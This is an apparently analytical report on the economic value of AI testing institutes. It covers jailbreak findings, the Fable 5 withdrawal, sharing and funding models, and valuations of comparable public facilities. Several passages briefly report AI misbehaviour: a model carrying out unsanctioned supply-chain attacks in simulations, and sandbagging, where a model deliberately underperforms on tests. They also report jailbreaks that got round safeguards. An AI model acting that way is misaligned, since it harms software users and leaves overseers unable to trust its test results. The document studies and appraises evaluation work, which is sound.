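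The government teams had a larger effect at Anthropic when they discovered a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this finding led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. A redesign is probably worth more than a single repair because it can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

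The developers wrote both accounts and published them on the same day, and AISI publicised them immediately. The developers and AISI all benefit from looking cooperative and effective. Still, a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so the findings and repairs are believable. The accounts are much weaker evidence of the amount of harm the repairs prevented, and neither company gives a figure.

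### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic took a model off the market after outside researchers found a flaw in its safeguards. It had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of these safeguards and Amazon told the White House, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success. The government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

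The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter stops Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. The filter also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

The evidence that the finding caused these changes is strong. Anthropic traces the order to Amazon's report and built the filter to block the behaviour the report described. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) gives the same sequence of events. Axios adds that at least five other companies called officials, so Amazon's report may not have been enough on its own.

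It is much less certain that the decision was a good one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Every one it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion, but a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously enough. Anthropic had money at stake, but outsiders can check its claim about other models.

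A test can do more harm than good if officials overreact to its results. In the worked example, suppose the flaw would do only £50 million of damage, but officials believe it would do £500 million and order a repair after every positive result. Without the test, the developer releases the model at an expected loss of £5 million. With it, the expected loss is £11.2 million, because society spends £60 million after each positive result to prevent £23.5 million of expected harm. The test is therefore worth minus £6.2 million, even though it is as accurate as before. If Anthropic is right about how minor the flaw was, something like this happened with Fable 5, which users lost access to for more than two weeks.

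The case is also weak evidence for the value of public institutes, because Amazon is a private company and a major investor in Anthropic. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and several other testers had spent thousands of hours in total on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's technique was narrower, so it doesn't contradict their results. Those negative results supported a release that Anthropic was already planning, and they would have been valuable mainly if Anthropic had been ready to delay the release after a positive result.

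### Delays and rules

OpenAI put off the full public launch of GPT-5.6 later that month at the US government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. Evaluations presumably informed that presentation, but neither this report nor Gold's gives a test result as the reason for the request, so the episode is weak evidence that outside testing delayed the release.

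The evidence that a test has changed a rule is also weak. President Trump's executive order on early government access to new models came out on 2 June, before Amazon's finding, so the finding can't have caused it. After the withdrawal, an unnamed official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. The letter that ended the controls is more concrete than that statement, but it applies to only one company. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, the letter records Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on protocols for future models, and the Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back.

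The episode may have a more useful effect on how people judge such findings. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion provides the counterfactual that an appraisal needs. If officials and developers agreed on how to answer it, they would be less likely to treat a £50 million flaw as a £500 million one.

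### One result and many decisions

Like a published test suite, a published result is worth the sum of what it is worth to each user. Suppose 200 firms use the same model. Each would lose £500,000 if the model has the flaw, and each could protect itself in advance for £60,000. These are the earlier figures divided by a thousand, so the test is worth £29,800 to each firm and nearly £6 million to all of them. The firms' risks are linked because the model is either flawed for all of them or for none, but their expected gains can still be added together.

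In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI can use that result when it trains its next model. A bank can use it to decide whether to let Astra change the bank's code without human review, and an insurer can use it to set the bank's premium. A month later AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training might undo the protection. Any laboratory planning to release such a model now has a reason not to rely on that safeguard alone.

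People have only a limited time to act on a published result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

An appraiser can't always add up the value of a test result across everyone who acts on it. If a positive result leads the developer to remove the flaw before release, the 200 firms no longer need to protect themselves against it. Counting their £6 million as well as the benefit of the repair would count the same prevented harm twice. The firms' gains are additional only when the developer doesn't act, or when they concern something the developer can't fix, such as whether the model suits a particular job.

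### Waiting when harm can't be undone

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours, but can't recall an open-weight model after people have copied it. This difference affects how much a test result is worth and when it has to arrive.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that if an action is irreversible and better information is on its way, waiting has a benefit that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. The benefit arises because people who wait can still respond to what they learn. It is called option value, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

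Suppose an open-weight model would bring society £70 million of benefits, with the same 10% chance of a flaw that does £500 million of harm. Releasing it now gives an expected net gain of £70 million minus £50 million, or £20 million. A three-month delay would lose £10 million of the benefits. If nobody learns anything in those months, waiting reduces the expected net gain to £10 million, so it is better to release at once.

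Suppose a perfect test will be ready in three months. If the model is sound, the developer releases it for a gain of £60 million, and if it isn't, the developer withholds it. Waiting is worth 90% of £60 million, or £54 million. With the imperfect test from the earlier example, waiting is worth £39.8 million. In both cases, waiting is now better than releasing at once. The delay is worthwhile only because of the test, since a pause without testing would cost £10 million and bring no benefit.

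If the developer could recall the model, the answer would change. It could release the model now and withdraw it in three months if the perfect test found a flaw. Suppose a tenth of the harm would have happened by then. A sound model would bring in £70 million, while a flawed one would bring £10 million of benefits and £50 million of harm before its withdrawal. The expected gain is

$$0.9 \times 70 + 0.1 \times (10 - 50) = 59$$

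This is more than the £54 million from waiting. Evaluators with limited staff therefore have a reason to test open-weight models before release and to accept later results for models that a developer can withdraw, unless a flaw in those models could do most of its damage before anyone reacted.

The value of information already includes option value, so adding the two would count the same benefit twice. Waiting for the imperfect test is worth £29.8 million more than waiting without it, exactly the test's value in the first example. Withholding a sound model that would bring £60 million costs society as much as spending £60 million on an unnecessary repair.

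Some AI harms might be irreversible even when the model can be withdrawn. Stelling and colleagues give AI-enabled biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems as examples. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also warns of potentially irreversible harms but notes that experts disagree about how likely they are. Delay can do irreversible harm too, for instance if a model would have helped doctors save patients who die in the meantime. The calculation has to count those losses against waiting.

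### Published estimates

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the information from an AI evaluation is worth in money, though one may exist in a government file or in a field that AI researchers seldom read. The closest work is *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which models how likely tests are to detect that an AI system has become dangerous.

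They place danger on a single scale. A model's true level is $y_t$, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The sensitivity of the tests at each level is $r(y)$. If the model has passed a threshold $y^*$, the chance that the tests reveal it is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.8 at every level. If a model is two units past the threshold, the tests have about an 80% chance of detecting it, which is the catch rate in the worked example. If it is one unit past, the chance is 55%. With that lower catch rate and the same rate of false alarms, the earlier formula gives the test a value of £18.8 million, down from £29.8 million. Tests are therefore least likely to detect a dangerous model when it has only just become dangerous, which is when a warning would give people the most time to prepare.

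Bova and colleagues call the value of information about dangerous capabilities "large" but give no figure, and their model couldn't produce one because it leaves out the harm a dangerous system would do. The model also assumes that tests never overstate the danger, so it leaves out false alarms. They do warn that competition between developers could prevent anyone from acting on the results.

An appraiser could measure some of the missing inputs. Developers know roughly what their repairs cost. Evaluators can estimate a test's catch rate by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the test finds. AISI did something similar in 2025 to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. The chance of a flaw and the harm it would do are much harder to estimate. In the worked example, lowering the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1% reduced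 the value of the test to zero.

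## Which wider gains count, and whose?

Governments that pay for AI testing usually claim that it does more than get flaws fixed. They also expect people to trust AI more and adopt it sooner, firms that sell checks on AI to grow, and other researchers to build on what the public testing body learns. Any of these gains could be worth more than the fixes, but all three are easy to overstate.

### Trust and faster adoption

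The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that AI assurance can increase confidence in AI and so support adoption and economic growth. Assurance means checking AI systems and giving other people evidence of how far they can rely on them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar claim for AISI's alignment research in February 2026, calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" (DSIT, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

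The consultancy BCG estimates that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to the UK's GDP over a decade. Nobody seems to have estimated what share of that a public testing body would be responsible for. If it were 0.1% of the lower figure, the body's contribution would be £400 million, well above AISI's planned £240 million over four years. If it were 0.001%, the contribution would be £4 million.

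Faster adoption also brings gains forward, which is worth less than creating new ones. If hospitals would have started using a tool worth £120 million a year anyway, and testing leads them to start three months sooner, the result is a one-off benefit of £30 million.

Testing can bring even that much only if distrust is what stops people from using AI that would help them, testing makes them trust it more, and the AI deserves that trust.

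Surveys disagree about how much distrust matters. Technopolis and IFF Research surveyed 3,500 British businesses in early 2025 for *AI Adoption Research*, a UK government report commissioned by DSIT. Only 16% used AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to. The most common reasons were that firms saw no need for AI or lacked the skills. Fewer firms raised ethical concerns, but those that did considered them the most significant barrier. The Australian government's *AI adoption insights* found that trust was the main barrier among small and medium-sized firms with no plans to adopt AI. The Tony Blair Institute found that 38% of British workers named lack of trust as a barrier, according to City AM's *Lack of trust in AI tempers Starmer’s tech push*.

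These answers are weak evidence of what people would do if they trusted AI more. A firm that distrusts AI may also have no use for it, and people use systems they have doubts about. ITPro's *AI adoption is accelerating in the UK* describes a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which found that British use was growing faster than trust. Half of the respondents had used AI for health or wellness in the previous six months. Testing may therefore increase adoption more in hospitals or banks, where mistakes do more harm, than in ordinary office work.

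There is some experimental evidence that a visible sign of testing changes attitudes. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label certifying that an auditor had approved them. The label increased both trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But the participants were judging imagined situations and could say they would use a system without having to use it.

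Most people never see the kind of testing that AISI does. In focus groups for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), 35 members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. The same research found that only 35% of business leaders were familiar with red-teaming, while 98% were familiar with risk assessments. A technical report from AISI is therefore unlikely to reassure many people in either group directly. It could still affect adoption through specialists such as insurers, who already consider assurance when deciding what to cover, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. TechUK is a trade association whose members include firms that sell technology, so it has an interest in the growth it describes.

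Whether the trust is warranted matters most, because persuading people to use a bad system does harm. Suppose each firm that adopts a product gains £10,000 if it works but loses £60,000 if it is faulty, and there is a 20% chance that it is faulty. Each firm would lose £4,000 on average by adopting it, so firms are right to hold back. If every product gets a quality mark, and the mark persuades 50 firms to adopt, their combined expected loss is £200,000. If a perfect test decides which products get the mark, the same 50 firms adopt only when the product works, and their combined expected gain is £400,000. Trust rises by the same amount after each award in both cases.

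Real assurance is somewhere between these extremes, but the UK government says in its roadmap that the quality of services on the British market is unclear. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A public body that exposes poor tools might reduce trust in AI and still do good.

An appraiser should count the benefit to adopters as part of the value of information, because a firm that adopts a sound model after seeing a test result is making a better decision. Adding a separate sum for "trust" would count the same benefit twice.

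### The assurance industry

The best-known forecast for this industry now looks far too high. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, reported that the global market for AI assurance technology could reach $276 billion by 2030. The figure comes from modelling by Juniper Ventures, which put the market at $1.6 billion in 2023, so sales would have to more than double every year for seven years. If British companies won 8.5% of a market that size, matching their share of cybersecurity sales in 2022, they would earn about £18 billion a year.

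Gartner (2026), a firm that forecasts technology spending, expects the world to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The market would then have to grow 36-fold in two years to reach Juniper Ventures' figure of $276 billion. Juniper Ventures also counted alignment methods and ways of marking AI-generated content, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030* gives a similarly low forecast from the research firm Dell'Oro. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) still repeated the older $276 billion figure in January, in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*.

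Even one firm's estimates can differ widely. In February, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million that year. In August, Gartner put spending on governance platforms at $275 million, though the February figure may include more than platforms.

The British forecasts measure gross value added (GVA), which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. The AI assurance industry's GVA was about £1.01 billion in 2024. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates that it could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continues, even if many of the present barriers remain. Most of that growth would happen anyway, so it can't count as a benefit of a new public programme. The government's roadmap raises the forecast to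 "over £18.8 billion" if the country overcomes barriers to adoption, but DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament on the same day, gives that figure as a maximum, "as much as £18.8 billion". That is about 60% more than the GVA of the whole British AI sector in 2024, which was £11.8 billion according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*.

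A more accurate forecast would still not measure social value. Suppose a company sells £10 million of AI audits to customers who would have paid up to £12 million. It spends £3 million on supplies and £6 million on wages, and keeps £1 million as profit, so its GVA is £7 million. But its staff could have earned £5.5 million doing equally useful work elsewhere. Society gains audits worth £12 million and gives up £3 million of supplies and £5.5 million of other work, so the net gain is £3.5 million, half the GVA.

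Sales can also rise without making anyone better off. If a new law makes every firm buy an audit that finds nothing, the industry grows and its customers lose money. Gartner's forecast that AI regulation will lead to $1 billion of compliance spending by 2030 is therefore partly a forecast of costs. Sharing a test can reduce sales while making developers better off. The £26 million that the eight developers saved this way would appear as a loss in a study of the industry's size.

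DSIT estimates that the AI assurance industry employs 12,572 people, but most of them would probably have other work if it didn't exist. The roadmap reports that assurance firms struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of AI, law and standards. Such people are in demand elsewhere, so firms will often hire them from a bank's security team or an AI developer. The gain is how much more useful they are in the new job, which may be large if AI testing is badly short of staff.

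A public evaluation body can still help this market in ways that an appraisal should count. Frontier Economics names four barriers to the market's growth, including that buyers struggle to judge what they are buying and that some of the benefits go to other people. If AISI publishes a sound method and buyers use it to reject worthless audits, the benefit is the better audits they get instead.

### Research that others build on

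Evaluation bodies also produce research that others use. When research benefits people who didn't pay for it, economists call those benefits spillovers. Spillovers are hard to trace because many people may use a result, one after another, over decades, so economists often estimate them for a whole economy.

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers gave a simple method in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020). They begin by assuming that all growth in income per person comes from research and development. If a country stopped all research for a year, it would save the cost but miss that year's growth, and its income would be lower in every later year. The ratio of benefits to costs is then

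$$\frac{g}{r \times s} = \frac{0.018}{0.05 \times 0.027} = 13.3$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth rate, $r$ the discount rate and $s$ the share of national income that goes on research. Some growth has other causes, and new ideas take time and further investment to pay off. After allowing for such things, Jones and Summers still find it hard to get an average return below $4 for each dollar.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimated the return to public research more directly in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They identified past changes to US research budgets that Congress had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracked business productivity afterwards. For research outside defence, they found returns of 150% to 300%, meaning that each extra dollar in the stock of publicly funded research added $1.50 to $3 to yearly output. They found no clear gain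 of this kind from defence research.

That contrast is a good reason not to apply the average return to an AI evaluation body. Much of such a body's work is protective, and preventing an attack may never show up in productivity figures, so the average could be too low as well as too high.

Returns also vary greatly within any one kind of research. Suppose 100 projects cost £1 million each, and ten of them bring £80 million of benefits each while the other 90 bring none. The average return is £8 for each pound, the same as DSIT's estimate for public research, but a project picked at random has a 90% chance of bringing no benefits.

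It is better to start from particular results. AISI's comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging could save other teams from repeating the work. If it spared 20 teams two months each, at £10,000 a month, the saving would be £400,000. Research that would never have happened without AISI's work is worth more, but an appraiser would have to identify it. Adding an average research return to these savings would count the savings twice, because the average already includes every benefit of research that economists can measure.

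### Who has standing?

National appraisals usually count only gains to the country's own residents. That rule is reasonable for a motorway, but most of the people who benefit from a finding about an AI model may live abroad.

The value of a project can change greatly depending on whose gains are counted. For example, US officials have valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $50 when they counted harm to the whole world and about $7 when they counted only harm to the United States.

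Suppose a testing facility costs £100 million and four countries benefit. The figures are invented, in millions of pounds.

| Country | Benefit | Ratio if it pays alone | Equal share of the cost | Net gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 25 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 0.4 | 25 | 15 |
| D | 30 | 0.3 | 25 | 5 |
| Together | 180 | 1.8 | 100 | 80 |

No country would build the facility alone, though together they gain £80 million from it. Free riding makes the agreement fragile. If D refuses to pay, the other three still do better by building the facility for £33.3 million each than by not building it, and D's gain rises from £5 million to £30 million.

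A country that counts only gains to its own residents can still count what it gets back from others. If AISI gives its results to CAISI and receives American results in return, a British appraisal should include the value of the American results to British residents. It should also include the gains from a larger British share of assurance exports, but in a worldwide appraisal the profits that British firms win from foreign rivals are cancelled out by the rivals' losses.

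*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) extends the free-rider argument to countries, which may invest too little in safety because the benefits cross borders. The researchers came mainly from Oxford University, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and institutions in China.

The value of a country's effort depends on how it combines with other countries' efforts, which can happen in three ways. Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 2 units. If efforts add up, as they might in writing common standards, the total is 16. If only the best effort counts, as with a technical breakthrough that anyone can copy, the result is 9. If safety depends on the weakest country, because an unsafe system developed there can harm everyone, the result is 2. One more unit of effort from the weakest country would raise the result by half in this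 third case but do nothing for a breakthrough. An excellent test suite is most like the breakthrough, so a second country gains little by building the same one. Basic monitoring is more like the weakest-country case, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for it abroad.

The paper also describes the limits of the idea. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few developers and governments that could do most may feel less responsible. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments may not want to share it with rivals. Developing countries may see safety requirements as another barrier to catching up. The paper gives no monetary estimate and recommends no particular policy. It is useful to an appraiser mainly because it shows why a national calculation is likely to undervalue a safety facility.

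### Sharing the cost

Countries could fund a joint institute as European countries fund CERN, with contributions that depend on national income. AISI's Alignment Project is a smaller example of shared funding. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of its total of about £27 million, and other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. A shared fund for grants is easier to agree on than a joint testing institute, which would need access to companies' secrets and possibly to classified information.

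Companies can also contribute in kind. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes an American consortium in which AI companies would provide access to their models and computing. In return, they would get help from government-funded researchers and early access to new security methods. Early access gives companies a reason to join, but it delays the benefit to everyone else.

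A levy would make every large developer pay whether or not it uses the facility, so none could leave the funding to others or withhold money after a bad result. If developers had combined sales of £60 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise £60 million a year, the same as AISI's planned budget. But a single country would find it hard to tax sales abroad, and companies with equal sales would pay the same amount whether their products were safe or dangerous.

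Fees for each test put more of the cost on those who use the facility most. They don't reduce the cost to society, because the developer loses what the institute gains. But they can change a national appraisal. If foreign developers paid £40 million towards country A's £100 million facility, A's own cost would fall to £60 million and its ratio would rise from 0.6 to 1. The ratio for everyone together would stay at 1.8.

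An institute that needs a developer's fees may hesitate to report bad news about that developer's model. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a similar problem in pollution audits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced random checks on their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports that these auditors were 80% less likely to say falsely that a factory met the limit, and that the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

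An AI testing institute could copy this arrangement by collecting fees into a common fund and deciding for itself which models to test and how thoroughly. But where early access to models is voluntary, it would still depend on developers, because a company that dislikes the institute's findings can refuse to hand over its next model.

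## What have valuations of comparable public facilities found?

Nobody seems to have published a full valuation of an AI testing institute, but economists have valued a particle collider, a network of measurement laboratories and a public collection of biological data. Like an AI testing institute, these facilities give away much of what they produce. The estimated benefits range from 1.2 to 102 times the cost, depending on the facility and the method. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the economists counted and what they assumed would have happened without the facility.

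### A particle collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides particles so that physicists can study the forces between them. In *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, Massimo Florio, Stefano Forte and Emanuela Sirtori estimate its costs from 1993 to 2025 at €13.5 billion and its benefits at €16.4 billion, an expected net gain of €2.9 billion and a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2.

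| Benefit | Who gains | How the economists valued it | € billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Students and young researchers | Higher pay over a 40-year career | 5.5 |
| Technology | Suppliers and users of free software | Extra profits and avoided cost | 5.3 |
| Discovery for its own sake | Taxpayers | A survey of willingness to pay | 3.2 |
| Culture | Visitors and people who follow the news | Travel costs and time spent | 2.1 |
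| Publications | Scientists outside the LHC | Time spent writing, reading and citing | 0.3 |

This total includes nothing for practical uses of the physics, because nobody can predict them. It also leaves out both the papers written by the LHC's own scientists and the cost of those scientists' time, because the economists assume the two are equal in value. Nearly 80% of the measured benefit comes from by-products such as trained people and free software.

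To value the training, an appraiser has to know what the students would have earned if they had never worked at the LHC. The economists wanted to compare former students with similar people who had trained elsewhere, but most of the students had left too recently, so they surveyed 384 current and former students instead. Those who already had jobs thought the LHC had raised their pay by 9.3% on average. The economists added 2.5% because some students had moved into better-paid industries, and applied the total to about 36,800 people. The estimate could be too high, since people able enough to get a place at the LHC might have earned more than their peers anyway.

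They handled uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave 19 of the uncertain quantities a range of possible values and specified which values were more likely. A computer then picked a value for each at random, calculated the net gain, and repeated this 10,000 times. Costs exceeded benefits in fewer than 9% of the runs.

That makes the result look safer than it is, because the simulation tests only the ranges the economists gave it. GEANT4, a free CERN program that simulates particles passing through matter, is useful in medicine and space research. The economists valued it at €2.8 billion, starting from its development cost of about €35 million and the roughly fifty organisations that use it. The simulation varied this figure by up to 30% either way, but did not test the case in which most of those organisations would otherwise have shared a substitute. Without the €2.8 billion,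 the LHC's expected net gain falls to about €0.1 billion.

The €3.2 billion for discovery is larger than the whole net gain, and it comes from a survey of university students. The economists multiplied the yearly sum students said they would pay by 30 years, without discounting. Discounting at the 3% rate they used for other benefits would reduce the €3.2 billion to about €2.1 billion and the net gain to €1.8 billion. They were cautious in other ways, since they assumed that nobody without a degree would pay anything, and the survey capped students' offers at €2 a year.

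*Early-Career Researchers' Perspective on Future Colliders* (2024) reports that a later analysis of the Future Circular Collider, CERN's proposed next machine, found that its measurable benefits would exceed its costs by 35%. The analysis also left out whatever was too hard to quantify.

### Software testing

A study of ordinary software testing is closer in subject to AI evaluation. NIST hired the Research Triangle Institute (RTI) to estimate what poor testing tools and standards cost the American economy. *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002) gives two estimates, $59.5 billion and $22.2 billion a year, because RTI used two counterfactuals.

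For the larger figure, $59.5 billion, RTI assumed that developers find every bug at the stage in which they create it, and no design mistake reaches the code. Nobody expects this to happen, so the figure is an upper limit, like the value of a perfect test. For the smaller figure, developers estimated what better tools would save them, and users estimated what they would save if their software had half as many bugs. In both cases, programmers make just as many mistakes but find them sooner.

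RTI surveyed 10 developers and 179 users of design software in the car and aerospace industries, and four developers and 98 users in financial services. Poor testing cost the car and aerospace industries $1.8 billion a year and financial services $3.3 billion, or about $5.2 billion together. (NIST's short summary of the study gives $5.85 billion instead.) RTI then worked out the cost per employee and applied it to the rest of the economy, so about 90% of the national estimate comes from industries that RTI didn't survey. The evidence is thin even within financial services, where developers' costs make up $2.3 billion of the $3.3 billion and RTI interviewed only four developers.

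The $22.2 billion saving also doesn't subtract the cost of the better tools, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement NIST could bring about.

RTI left out software failures that kill people or cause catastrophes because it considered them beyond the scope of the study. The costs it counted are mostly staff time that companies spend finding, fixing and working around bugs. A similar valuation of an AI safety institute would count the ordinary faults that developers already have good reason to look for and leave out dangerous capabilities.

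### Measurement laboratories

The National Physical Laboratory and several other laboratories maintain Britain's measurement standards through a programme called the National Measurement System. Nayak, Dias and King (2026), in *The Economic Impact of the National Measurement System Programme*, estimated what Britain would lose if the programme closed.

The estimate assumes that without a domestic laboratory, firms could send their instruments to a foreign one, such as the one in the Netherlands. This would cost more, so about a third of the businesses that now benefit from precise calibrations, which check an instrument against a high-quality standard, would settle for basic ones. Their quality checks would then reject 0.35% of sound products, up from 0.30%. Because the checks would be less useful, firms would do fewer of them and save £317 million a year. But production would become less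 efficient, and national output would fall by £1.1 billion, so the net loss to the private sector would be £783 million a year.

The laboratories also help firms develop new products. Nayak and colleagues value this at £225 million a year, for which firms spend £55 million. The government spent about £80 million a year on the programme in the period they studied.

They conclude that each pound of public money brings £10.92 of net benefit. Benefits are about £1,325 million a year and costs are £452 million, of which £372 million is firms' own spending on testing and on work with the laboratories. The benefit-cost ratio is about 2.9. The £10.92 and the ratio describe the same result, but the £10.92 counts only public money as a cost. Comparing it with the LHC's ratio of 1.2 exaggerates the programme's advantage, because the LHC's ratio includes the contributions of many other organisations.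 *A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact* (Qureshi, Olokesusi and King, 2026) gives a higher figure, £12.79 of net social value for each pound of the department's spending.

These are average returns, which are useful for deciding whether to close the whole programme. A minister deciding whether to cut the budget by 5% needs the marginal return, the benefit from the last pounds spent. Nayak and colleagues estimate this at £6.86 for each pound. It is lower than the average because the damage from a partial cut builds up over about six years, while the laboratories continue to maintain existing standards. The gap could be bigger for an AI institute, since its first few specialists might find the most serious faults and the last few might add little. But the last few could add the most if a team is useless below a certain size.

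The main weakness is that the £1.1 billion is only 0.09% of a £1.2 trillion economy. A change that small would not be visible in national statistics, so nobody could tell afterwards whether the estimate was right. If the true figure were 0.05%, the fall in output would be £600 million. With the saving on tests unchanged, the private return from better measurement would then drop from £9.79 to about £3.54 for each pound.

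Much of the £225 million from product development is also assumed. The economists start with about £57 million of extra wages at 429 firms that regularly use the laboratories. They double this to allow for profits, and double it again for benefits to other firms. Both multipliers come from research on innovation in general.

The laboratories' apparent effect on firm survival depends heavily on the comparison group. About 0.6% of regularly supported firms close each year, against 5% of all British businesses. But Qureshi and colleagues also compare them with a matched control group, whose closure rate is about 2%, and this removes two-thirds of the difference. Some of the remaining difference may not be due to the laboratories, because a firm counts as regularly supported only if it received help in at least five years out of six, so it must have stayed in business for most of that time.

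Economists at the National Physical Laboratory wrote both documents, and the first sets out the business case for the programme's funding, so they have a reason to prefer high figures. But they also published the spreadsheet with their calculations, so a sceptic can change an assumption and see how the figures change.

### Shared biological data

The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) gives researchers free access to databases of genes, proteins and other biological information. Beagrie and Houghton valued it with several methods in *The Value and Impact of the European Bioinformatics Institute* (2016) and repeated the exercise five years later. The second study covered 44 data resources and had more than 4,900 survey respondents, according to Charles Beagrie Ltd's *New Report on the Value and Impact of Open Data*. The table shows the yearly results from EMBL-EBI (2021), which puts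 the cost to the institute and its collaborators at £110 million a year.

| Measure | What it counts | Value per year | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access value | Time that users spend reaching the data | £465 million | 4 |
| Willingness to pay | What users say they would pay | £1.25 billion | 11 |
| Use value | Time that users spend working with the data | £5.5 billion | 49 |
| Efficiency | Working time that users save | £2.6 billion to £11 billion | 23 to 102 |

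An appraiser can't add these up, because they are different ways of measuring largely the same benefit.

Access value is the easiest to calculate. EMBL-EBI (2018) explains that the first study multiplied the median time a user took to find the data, five minutes, by the average hourly cost of the user's time and by the number of visits in a year. The reasoning is that people wouldn't spend £4 of their time on something worth less than £4 to them, so the result is a minimum. But if the website became slower and people took ten minutes to find the same data, access value would double even though everyone was worse off.

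Use value has a similar problem. A researcher who spends a day with the data could have spent it on other useful work, so the institute's benefit is only the difference in value between the two.

The efficiency measure comes closest to what an appraisal needs, because it estimates how much more time the same work would take without the data. It is also the least precise. The result varies by a factor of four depending on whether the saving applies only to the time researchers spend with the institute's data (the low figure) or to all their working time (the high figure).

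The researchers also asked people how much money they would accept to give up access, which came to £68,600 a year for each respondent. Such answers are usually much higher than willingness to pay. People's wealth limits what they can offer to pay but not the compensation they can ask for, and people tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. An appraiser who wants a cautious figure would use willingness to pay.

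Stated values can also change greatly between surveys. In the first study, according to EMBL-EBI (2016), access value was £270 million a year and users' stated value was £322 million. Five years later, access value had risen by 72%, while stated value had almost quadrupled. Researchers may have come to depend much more on the data, but a different sample or wording could have had the same effect. Charles Beagrie Ltd's *New report* gives the first study's estimate of the efficiency gain as at least £1 billion worldwide, so a British appraisal that counted only British residents would include only part of it.

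The *EMBL EBI impact report 2026* (2026) also attributes part of the institute's value to its staff, who check the data, put them into standard formats and link them together. A shared test suite is similar. Anyone can write a hundred questions about computer security, but evaluators gain more from a set that someone has checked for errors, that runs on common software and that other teams have already used on other models.

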